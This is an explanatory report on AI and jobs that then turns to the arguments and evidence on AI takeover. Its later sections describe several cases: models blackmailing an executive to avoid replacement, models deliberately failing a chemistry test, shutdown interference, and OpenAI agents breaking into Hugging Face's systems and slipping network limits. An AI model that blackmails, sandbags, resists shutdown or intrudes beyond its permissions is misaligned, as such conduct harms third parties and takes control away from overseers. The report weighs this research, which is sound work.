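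Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that firms accept a beginner's low output and need for supervision because the beginner will become a skilled employee. Beginners who work from home take more effort to supervise and learn less from colleagues, so hiring them is less worthwhile. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Natalia Emanuel and co-authors, in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues got 18% more feedback. The same team estimates that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, finds that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but he finds no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

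When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis, the 18-point decline shrank only to 15 points. They found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls.

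AI is a poor explanation for how the relative decline in junior hiring began, but a better one for why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, six years after the shift to remote work. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published on Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming says the decline began in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Lambert and Schindler date the break to late 2022, but hardly any firm could have reorganised its recruitment by then around a chatbot released on 30 November.

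Deming suggests that the two causes may be connected. In his account, remote work forced firms to split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could pass around on a computer, which made the tasks easier to hand to AI. If he is right, it may not be possible to divide the decline neatly between the two causes.

### Danish firms that encourage AI

A more direct test is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of estimating what AI could do in each occupation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys on AI use to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little effect on either.

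Their 2026 follow-up is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is causing young workers' difficulties. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms promoting it to cut back on them most.

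The Danish comparison could understate AI's effect on jobs by making the two groups of firms look more alike than they should. Employees use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI may stop recruiting because it expects to adopt it soon or is losing customers to a rival that already has. But these problems would have to hide a large effect almost completely, so the Danish result is still some evidence against one.

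### Faster work without fewer workers

Large gains in individual output are compatible with these small effects, partly because Amdahl's law applies to ordinary companies as well as to AI research. Suppose a software company's developers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI triples their coding speed. If they shift the saved time to planning, testing and dealing with customers, they finish about 36% more software, and the company doesn't have to employ fewer people.

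The company could instead make the same amount of software with 27% fewer developers. Its choice depends on whether customers want more software, as with the catalogue writers, and on what its managers expect. A company that expects to need fewer developers in two years may leave vacancies unfilled now without dismissing anyone, which would look much like the pattern in the payroll data.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

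Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that the Miami Herald reported, citing CNBC. That is about 0.2% of the 29 million jobs that Briggs says are lost in the US in a normal year.

The count could be too high because companies that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, can blame layoffs on AI and tell investors they are becoming more efficient. Critics call this "AI washing". A company may also believe its claim and still be wrong, if it dismisses staff because of an AI system that later turns out not to do their work.

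The count could also be too low, because a firm that wants to avoid angering its staff or customers has reason to give an explanation other than AI. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October to more than 30,000, while it was pushing hard into AI. The company said it was reducing bureaucracy. According to Fortune (2026), the Yale findings lend this explanation some support, but outsiders can't check it.

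More importantly, layoff counts leave out jobs that employers decide not to advertise. Axios said in 2025 that its managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could fill it, and predicted that every chief executive would soon do the same in private. If the main effect of AI is on hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues find, these counts miss most of it, even if every employer is honest.

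### How quickly firms adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the lack of a large effect is to be expected for a long time yet. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Invention can be very fast without speeding up adoption. Electric motors, for example, brought large gains only after factory owners redesigned buildings and workflows around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test each use carefully.

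The number of people who have tried generative AI doesn't show how much they use it. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had tried it, but they were using it for only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

Business adoption had since grown to 23% of US establishments by October 2026. If the share had been zero when ChatGPT came out and kept growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half in about 2031. That would be much faster than electric motors and personal computers, which took about 20 years, but too late for Amodei's deadline. The comparison probably overstates how quickly AI is changing work, because an establishment can count as a user when a few employees ask a chatbot for help, even if no jobs have been redesigned.

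Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that 17% fewer firms adopted AI for the first time in September than in July. The gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40% to 29% over the same period. These figures from one vendor may indicate a pause, but two months is too short to establish a trend.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents can work with the programs an office already has, and that a supplier can deliver them to every customer on the same day. Amodei told Axios that firms would move from using AI as an aid to having it do the job in "as little as a couple of years or less". New companies can also avoid the reorganisation by building around AI from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that such start-ups are leaner and employ more senior people. Their main sample would exclude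 them, because it includes only firms that have existed since at least 2021.

This reply is convincing about how quickly AI agents can be installed, but less convincing about how quickly they can be trusted. An insurer can give an agent access to its claims system in an afternoon, but it still has to find out how often the agent pays the wrong person and who is liable when it does. Better models would shorten that process but not eliminate it. Adoption in years rather than decades seems plausible for office work that is easy to check, such as programming, but hospitals and courts look much more like the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

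### How large an effect would have to be

None of these studies could detect a small effect. The margins below follow from the standard errors and confidence intervals that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Each row compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and group | Difference in growth | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −18 points | ±7 points |
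| ADP, ages 35–40, to June 2026 | 0 points | ±6 points |
| Census Bureau survey, youngest workers, 2022–24 | −2 points | ±3 points |
| Same survey, professional, information and financial services only | −21 points | ±14 points |

The second row matters most for the claim that experienced workers are safe. If AI had reduced employment among 35–40-year-olds in the most exposed jobs by 5%, the drop might not have been detectable even in this very large payroll sample. All four comparisons would also miss any effect that was the same for exposed and unexposed jobs, such as AI making the whole economy grow faster or slower.

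National statistics are even less likely to reveal small effects. If AI were eliminating 20,000 jobs a month and none of those people found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points in a year. A loss of that size could go unnoticed for a long time, since the government revised its estimate of job growth for September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. The rise in unemployment that Amodei described could not go unnoticed for long, because reaching 10% by May 2030 would require the number of people out of work to grow by an average of about 240,000 a month from December 2026.

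## Taking over the world: the argument step by step

In an AI takeover, AI systems would decide what happens in the world, against people's wishes. The usual argument for expecting one doesn't require machines that are conscious or hate anyone. It has five premises:

1. People build AI systems that make plans and act on them.
2. Training gives some of these systems aims that nobody intended.
3. For almost any such aim, power and staying switched on are useful.
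4. The systems become able to outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop them.
5. People fail to correct the problem in time.

The most detailed version of the argument is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

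AI agents already plan and act, so the first premise is now the least controversial. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build such systems, for example because collections of specialised programs could do the same work. Companies are now rushing to sell general-purpose agents, which makes a lack of incentive look less likely than it did in 2021.

### An agent that collected keys

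Developers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour, because they can't write an aim into it. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded behaviour. This can go wrong in two ways, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates both with small experiments.

The reward may measure the wrong thing. One simulated agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

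Even with the right reward, a system can learn a different aim that happened to work during training. Researchers rewarded another agent for opening chests in a maze, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was always a good move, and nothing in the training distinguished collecting keys from opening chests as an aim. When the researchers moved the agent to mazes with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

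Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about advanced AI. The maze agent was trained only on mazes, while a language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

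But a system can understand what people want without trying to do it, just as a con artist understands honesty. A system with a harmful aim would also have reason to give GPT-4o's answer, because a frank answer would get it retrained. The conversation is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would follow orders absurdly literally, but weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task when nobody is watching.

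Thorstad makes a stronger point about how bad the unintended aim has to be. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it is no cause for worry. For a takeover, the aim must be so far off that the system would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve it. He knows of no system whose aim has gone nearly that wrong in a new environment.

### Fetching coffee

The third premise, called instrumental convergence, is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this standard statement of it in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so preventing that serves its goal. Money and computing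 power would also help with this goal and almost any other.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. Shutdown comes first in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would come first in 1% of rankings. Staying on is therefore useful for most goals, even though survival isn't part of any of them.

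Thorstad objects that the same reasoning can predict harmless behavior. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, Dreamland contains the best outcome in five out of six possible rankings, so most agents should go there. Either the danger is easy to remove, or counting possible goals is a poor guide to how a real system will behave. The second conclusion seems right, because developers don't choose a system's goals at random.

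The premise doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Companies train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and an agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off.

Even if power is useful to an AI system, it doesn't follow that the system will seek it, still less that it will seek enough to disempower everyone permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the argument can reply that a badly trained system may lack such scruples. That is a fair reply, but the danger then depends on how badly training has gone, which makes instrumental convergence much less of an independent reason for alarm.

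Yann LeCun also objects to this premise. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in social groups, and there is no reason to expect it in a machine without this history. This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but the coffee robot has a reason to stop someone from reaching the switch even without a drive to dominate.

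LeCun also proposes designing systems that can choose only plans that satisfy built-in guardrails. If the guardrails worked, a very capable system would be safe even though power would be useful to it. But someone would have to specify the guardrails correctly, and the tomato experiment shows that this is difficult even in a simple environment.

### Whether ability brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the fourth premise and include a diagram comparing two routes from greater ability to loss of control. Their blog post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains the difference. People who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that assumption, because a system's power depends on what people let it do, and therefore on institutions,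 incentives and regulation. For example, an agent that checks a company's invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay them. If it has no access to the company's money, it can't spend it, however clever it becomes.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies its view of slow adoption to risks as well. It argues that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, so each step between a new ability and its effects gives people a chance to intervene.

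One reply is that people will hand over the power themselves, so AI systems wouldn't need to outwit anyone. An agent that has to ask permission for every payment is less useful than one that doesn't. Carlsmith expects the less responsible companies and governments to take the risk first, and the others to feel pressure to follow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes such a gradual route among the ways people might lose control, with AI systems replacing people throughout the economy and politics.

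A system might also take power that nobody granted. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that an internet connection is enough to obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical work without meeting them. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. That is a problem for anyone relying on access rules, although breaking into one company is far from controlling the world.

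*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that doesn't guarantee they will stay gradual.

The argument depends on how much ability a takeover would require. Soares imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines, lets them spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle to building them is the quality of the thinking required. Carlsmith replies that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most useful here because it implies that restrictions raise the level of ability needed. Good institutions could raise it further, though the argument doesn't establish that ability could never overcome restrictions.

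### Learning from smaller failures

Engineers have made aircraft very safe by investigating crashes and fixing the causes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects something similar with AI. In an interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he predicts that AI will fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. He points to the large amount of research on fairness that began after people noticed unfair systems.

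Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so preparing for the worst is prudent. This is a sensible reason for precautions, but it gives no grounds for thinking correction will fail.

Carlsmith argues that a system with a long-term aim may behave well for years after its release, for as long as an open bid for power would probably be caught. Developers would then learn only from the clumsier systems that revealed themselves. A system would have to understand its situation to behave this way, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use.

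Another obstacle is that a careful company loses business to a careless one if the safer method makes its system slower or less capable. Soares also doubts that even a very expensive warning would be enough, and gives the response to Covid as his example. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Finally, correcting AI systems after deployment seems to require power comparable or superior to theirs, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of Carlsmith's report. Gradual correction is therefore likely to work as long as failures are visible and people can still reverse them. It would not help if the first serious failure stayed hidden until it was too late, which is possible, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

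### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith divides the argument slightly differently, into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
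| Some of the systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The last premise is a value judgement, so someone who expects AI successors to create a good world without people in charge would give it a lower probability.

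Most of the uncertainty is about the two premises at 40%, which concern how hard safety is and whether the damage grows into a full takeover. Raising both to 80% gives a result of 21% and lowering both to 10% gives 0.3%, so two people who agree on the other four premises can still differ by a factor of 64. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his results ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

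The rapid progress of recent years has a limited direct effect on the result, which would rise only to 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. But if such a system arrives sooner, there is less time for safety research, so the later probabilities should rise too. Soares, for instance, would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Moderate changes to three premises would be enough to reach 10%, such as raising the first from 65% to 81% and two others from 40% to 50%.

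### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Critics say such calculations are prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the result. A person who assigns 50% to every premise gets 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six, even though they know no more about AI in one case than in the other. Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he assigned 65%, 35% and 20%. He again got about 5%, but concedes that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

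People may also forget that the premises are connected. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be deeply difficult or fairly easy, and two of the premises each have a 70% chance of being true if it is difficult and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 40% chance overall, and the probability that both are true is half of 49% plus half of 1%, or 25%. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives only 16%, because it ignores that the premises tend to be true together. Multiplication gives the correct answer if the second figure is the probability of the second premise given that the first is true, which is 62.5%.

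A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Soares argues that survival, too, may require several things to go right. People might need at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The figures are only an illustration, but treating survival as the outcome with many conditions reverses the conclusion. Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't need all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He adds that some predictions do have many independent parts, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

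The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as an upper limit. But it can't show that the probability is high, because anyone can raise or lower the estimate by choosing which outcome to divide into steps.

For the three-premise version, Soares gave odds of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's result. The first premise, about when AI will arrive, accounts for only a factor of 1.3. The difficulty of safety accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the chance that unsafe systems cause a catastrophe accounts for a factor of almost 5.

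### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. The book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, human extinction is close to certain. It doesn't predict that anyone will build one, so the first premise becomes a condition. The premises about unintended aims, outmanoeuvring people and failed correction become much stronger claims.

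Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for competence also favours systems that pursue goals, because these score better on many tasks. Developers can't choose the goals, since nobody knows how to read or edit a model's numbers for this purpose. They consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that the resulting goals would match human values. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith had earlier told Soares that he didn't find the comparison especially strong evidence, because developers can check whether a system's aims have drifted, while evolution involved no such check.

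They use the chess program Stockfish to explain why people would lose. A person who plays against it can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The superintelligence would not have to hate anyone, because it would have uses for the resources that people need to live. The analogy explains well why a critic can't demand the exact plan in advance. However, both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and even Stockfish loses to a modest player if it starts without its queen and rooks. AI would start with very little power, so Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power also applies here. The analogy works only if the AI is superior enough to overcome that disadvantage, or if people have already given it most of the power.

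In their account, developers could not correct a fatal mistake because there would be no second attempt. They can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must then work the first time on a system that could. This is the most direct reply to the hope that developers will learn from smaller failures. The argument is persuasive if AI ability jumps suddenly, but less so if it grows in steps small enough that each system resembles the last.

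For a takeover to be 95% likely once someone has built a superintelligence, these three premises would need an average probability of more than 98%. The arguments about opaque goals and a single attempt make a takeover a serious possibility, but they don't justify that much confidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want all countries to halt large-scale development of general AI. They might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

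## Taking over the world: what tests and incidents show

No AI system is known to have tried to take power over humanity, so the evidence concerns separate parts of the takeover argument. Researchers test whether models deceive people or break rules, usually in invented situations where doing so would help the model reach its goal. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computers.

### Blackmail in an invented company

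Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments for Anthropic in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one version, they told the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

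Blackmail almost disappeared in a control version where nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's, so the behaviour was mainly a response to the situation rather than a random fault. Explicit orders not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but didn't eliminate it.

Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, and they made the affair hard to miss. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. The researchers knew of no such case in real use.

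They also ran a version in which they asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was a test. A model's stated beliefs are weak evidence of why it acts as it does, but the difference suggests that safety tests can make models look better behaved than they are.

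### Deception and shutdown

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to reduce it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, models found a document implying that they would not be released if they did too well in a chemistry exam, and some gave wrong answers on purpose.

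Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and its smaller o4-mini 8.7%. Researchers then trained both models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness lowers the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the models behaving better when they suspect a test.

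A third experiment shows how a high rate of misbehaviour can be misread. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of mathematics problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they finished. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reported that o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind added a sentence making clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the interference stopped completely. In this set-up, confusion about which instruction mattered more explains the result better than a drive to survive.

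### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July 2026. The company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and data that other developers download.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

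Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain the agents, so people did stop them.

The agents used someone else's servers as a means to an end, much as the takeover argument predicts. But their goal was apparently to learn about a test, which is very far from planning to take power over people.

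Several other incidents followed or came to light:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations since April, during tests that it had configured wrongly, and it disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.
- OpenAI agents probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.
- OpenAI announced in September that it had found a new batch of misaligned behaviour, including an unreleased model that told itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.
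- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found this kind of behaviour in a fully simulated network. It gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a hacking task and switched off OpenAI's filters against misuse. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

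### Warning sign, weak fence or role-play

Critics of the takeover argument don't deny that these events happened. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI. He says the company took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let large numbers loose in "poorly fenced digital wilds". He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one wins a navigation contest.

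TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* also mentions weak security, but describes the agents' apparent malice as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games. On this view, a language model continues the story it is given, so in a hacking test it continues a story about hackers.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
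|---|---|
| Early form of the behaviour that leads to takeover | Agents break rules they clearly understand, during ordinary work, and do so more often when they think nobody is watching |
| Badly fenced test | Agents stay within the limits once developers state them clearly, even if they still have the access to go further |
| Role-play | The behaviour disappears when the same choice comes up without a dramatic story or a hacking assignment |

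The shutdown experiment fits the second row, since one clear sentence was enough. The blackmail experiment is harder to dismiss as role-play, because Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it took the situation for real. Still, the company's emails resembled the plot of a thriller. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the AI Security Institute, compares research on deceptive AI with work in the 1970s by scientists who hoped to find language in apes and read too much into striking anecdotes. The paper calls for proper control conditions.

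Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why 700 of them tried. The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra also suggest that such behaviour may become more common as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend. In both cases, though, the developers or testers had asked for hacking of some kind. A similar break-in by agents doing a company's bookkeeping would be much stronger evidence for the first explanation.

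Role-play would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that plays a hacker on a real network does the same damage as one that intends harm.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI could kill everyone. Their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They looked for a counterexample in which an AI used nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

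Extinction is a very demanding standard. Killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction.

The team did consider engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They also found that some industrial greenhouse gases are potent enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange production of a few hundred megatons while evading international monitoring. Vermeer's conclusion is therefore more modest than the original hypothesis. He thinks it would be immensely hard for AI to kill everyone, but not absurd to say that it could.

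An AI would need four things, and the team concluded that it would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going after society has collapsed

The July attack involved a little of the third, since OpenAI took days to link the attack to its agents. Nothing in the 2026 incidents resembles the fourth. Agents run in data centres, which soon stop working without people to supply electricity and replace broken parts.

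An important gap in RAND's analysis is that it takes the threats one at a time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) argue in *Extinction of the human species* that catastrophes can trigger or worsen one another. For example, a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with an epidemic.

The other gap concerns the first item on the list. Nate Soares's argument requires only an AI that has other uses for what people need to live, not one that aims to kill them, whereas Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident. Both claims could be true, because Vermeer's scenarios use means that exist now, while Soares imagines AIs that have already built their own industry.

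### What happens in the laboratory

RAND's findings make biology the most important case, and it is also where an AI would most obviously need a way to do physical work. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a design is only the start. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions. He said the order, timing and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He added that if this were easy, designing medicines would be easy too.

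Xing adds that designs for chemical weapons have long been on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the supply chains. This is good evidence that information alone isn't enough to make them, but it is less reassuring if an AI system could also find suppliers, forge documents and pay people to collect deliveries.

A randomised trial has tested part of Xing's argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of practical tasks over eight weeks, using either language models or the internet alone. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

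With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and co-authors pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI lowering the chance of success somewhat or more than doubling it. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show what the models of late 2026 would do.

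It also has little bearing on the worry of Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Larsen points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter and more strategic system "tricking a human into building it and releasing it". The person in his scenario would have the practical skill that Hong's participants lacked, so the AI would only need to deceive that person. This seems more plausible than an AI guiding a beginner, but the system would still have to keep up a plan and a deception for a long time, through experiments that often fail.

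Soares thinks a self-improving AI might not need to deceive anyone, because it could use an automated laboratory. Xing's objection fully applies here, since the AI would have to gain control of such a laboratory or assemble the equipment for one.

### Robots that build robots

Robots could eventually do both the physical work and the maintenance that an AI would need. Soares thinks the danger begins once robots can build power plants and the factories that make more robots. He says people might pass that point without noticing and find that they can no longer switch the AI off. Such robots would let an AI carry on without people, which is the ability on RAND's list furthest from anything AI can do now.

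In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It says existing safety practices for machines connected to computers could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Those robots do not exist yet. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the humanoid robot Optimus to consumers, and a factory where robots make robots without human workers would be much harder to achieve.

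### Whether the claim can be tested

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Soares answers that an AI able to improve itself would find methods beyond human imagination, so the details of how people would die are irrelevant. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving". He accepts it in a debate, but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates.

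Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that Jacob Coxon has conceded part of the criticism, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to work on it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example of what Khlaaf is asking for. In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air could lose it, and found that it could not. They could do this because they knew which quantities to compare, whereas nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

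Khlaaf is right that no evidence can count against the claim in its most general form, if any failure to find a way for AI to take over is treated as proof that the AI would be cleverer than the people looking for one. But researchers can test parts of the argument by measuring whether agents keep to clear rules when they believe nobody is watching, whether AI helps people complete laboratory work, and how long a factory or data centre can run unattended. If all three results stayed reassuring as models became more capable, people should become much less worried.

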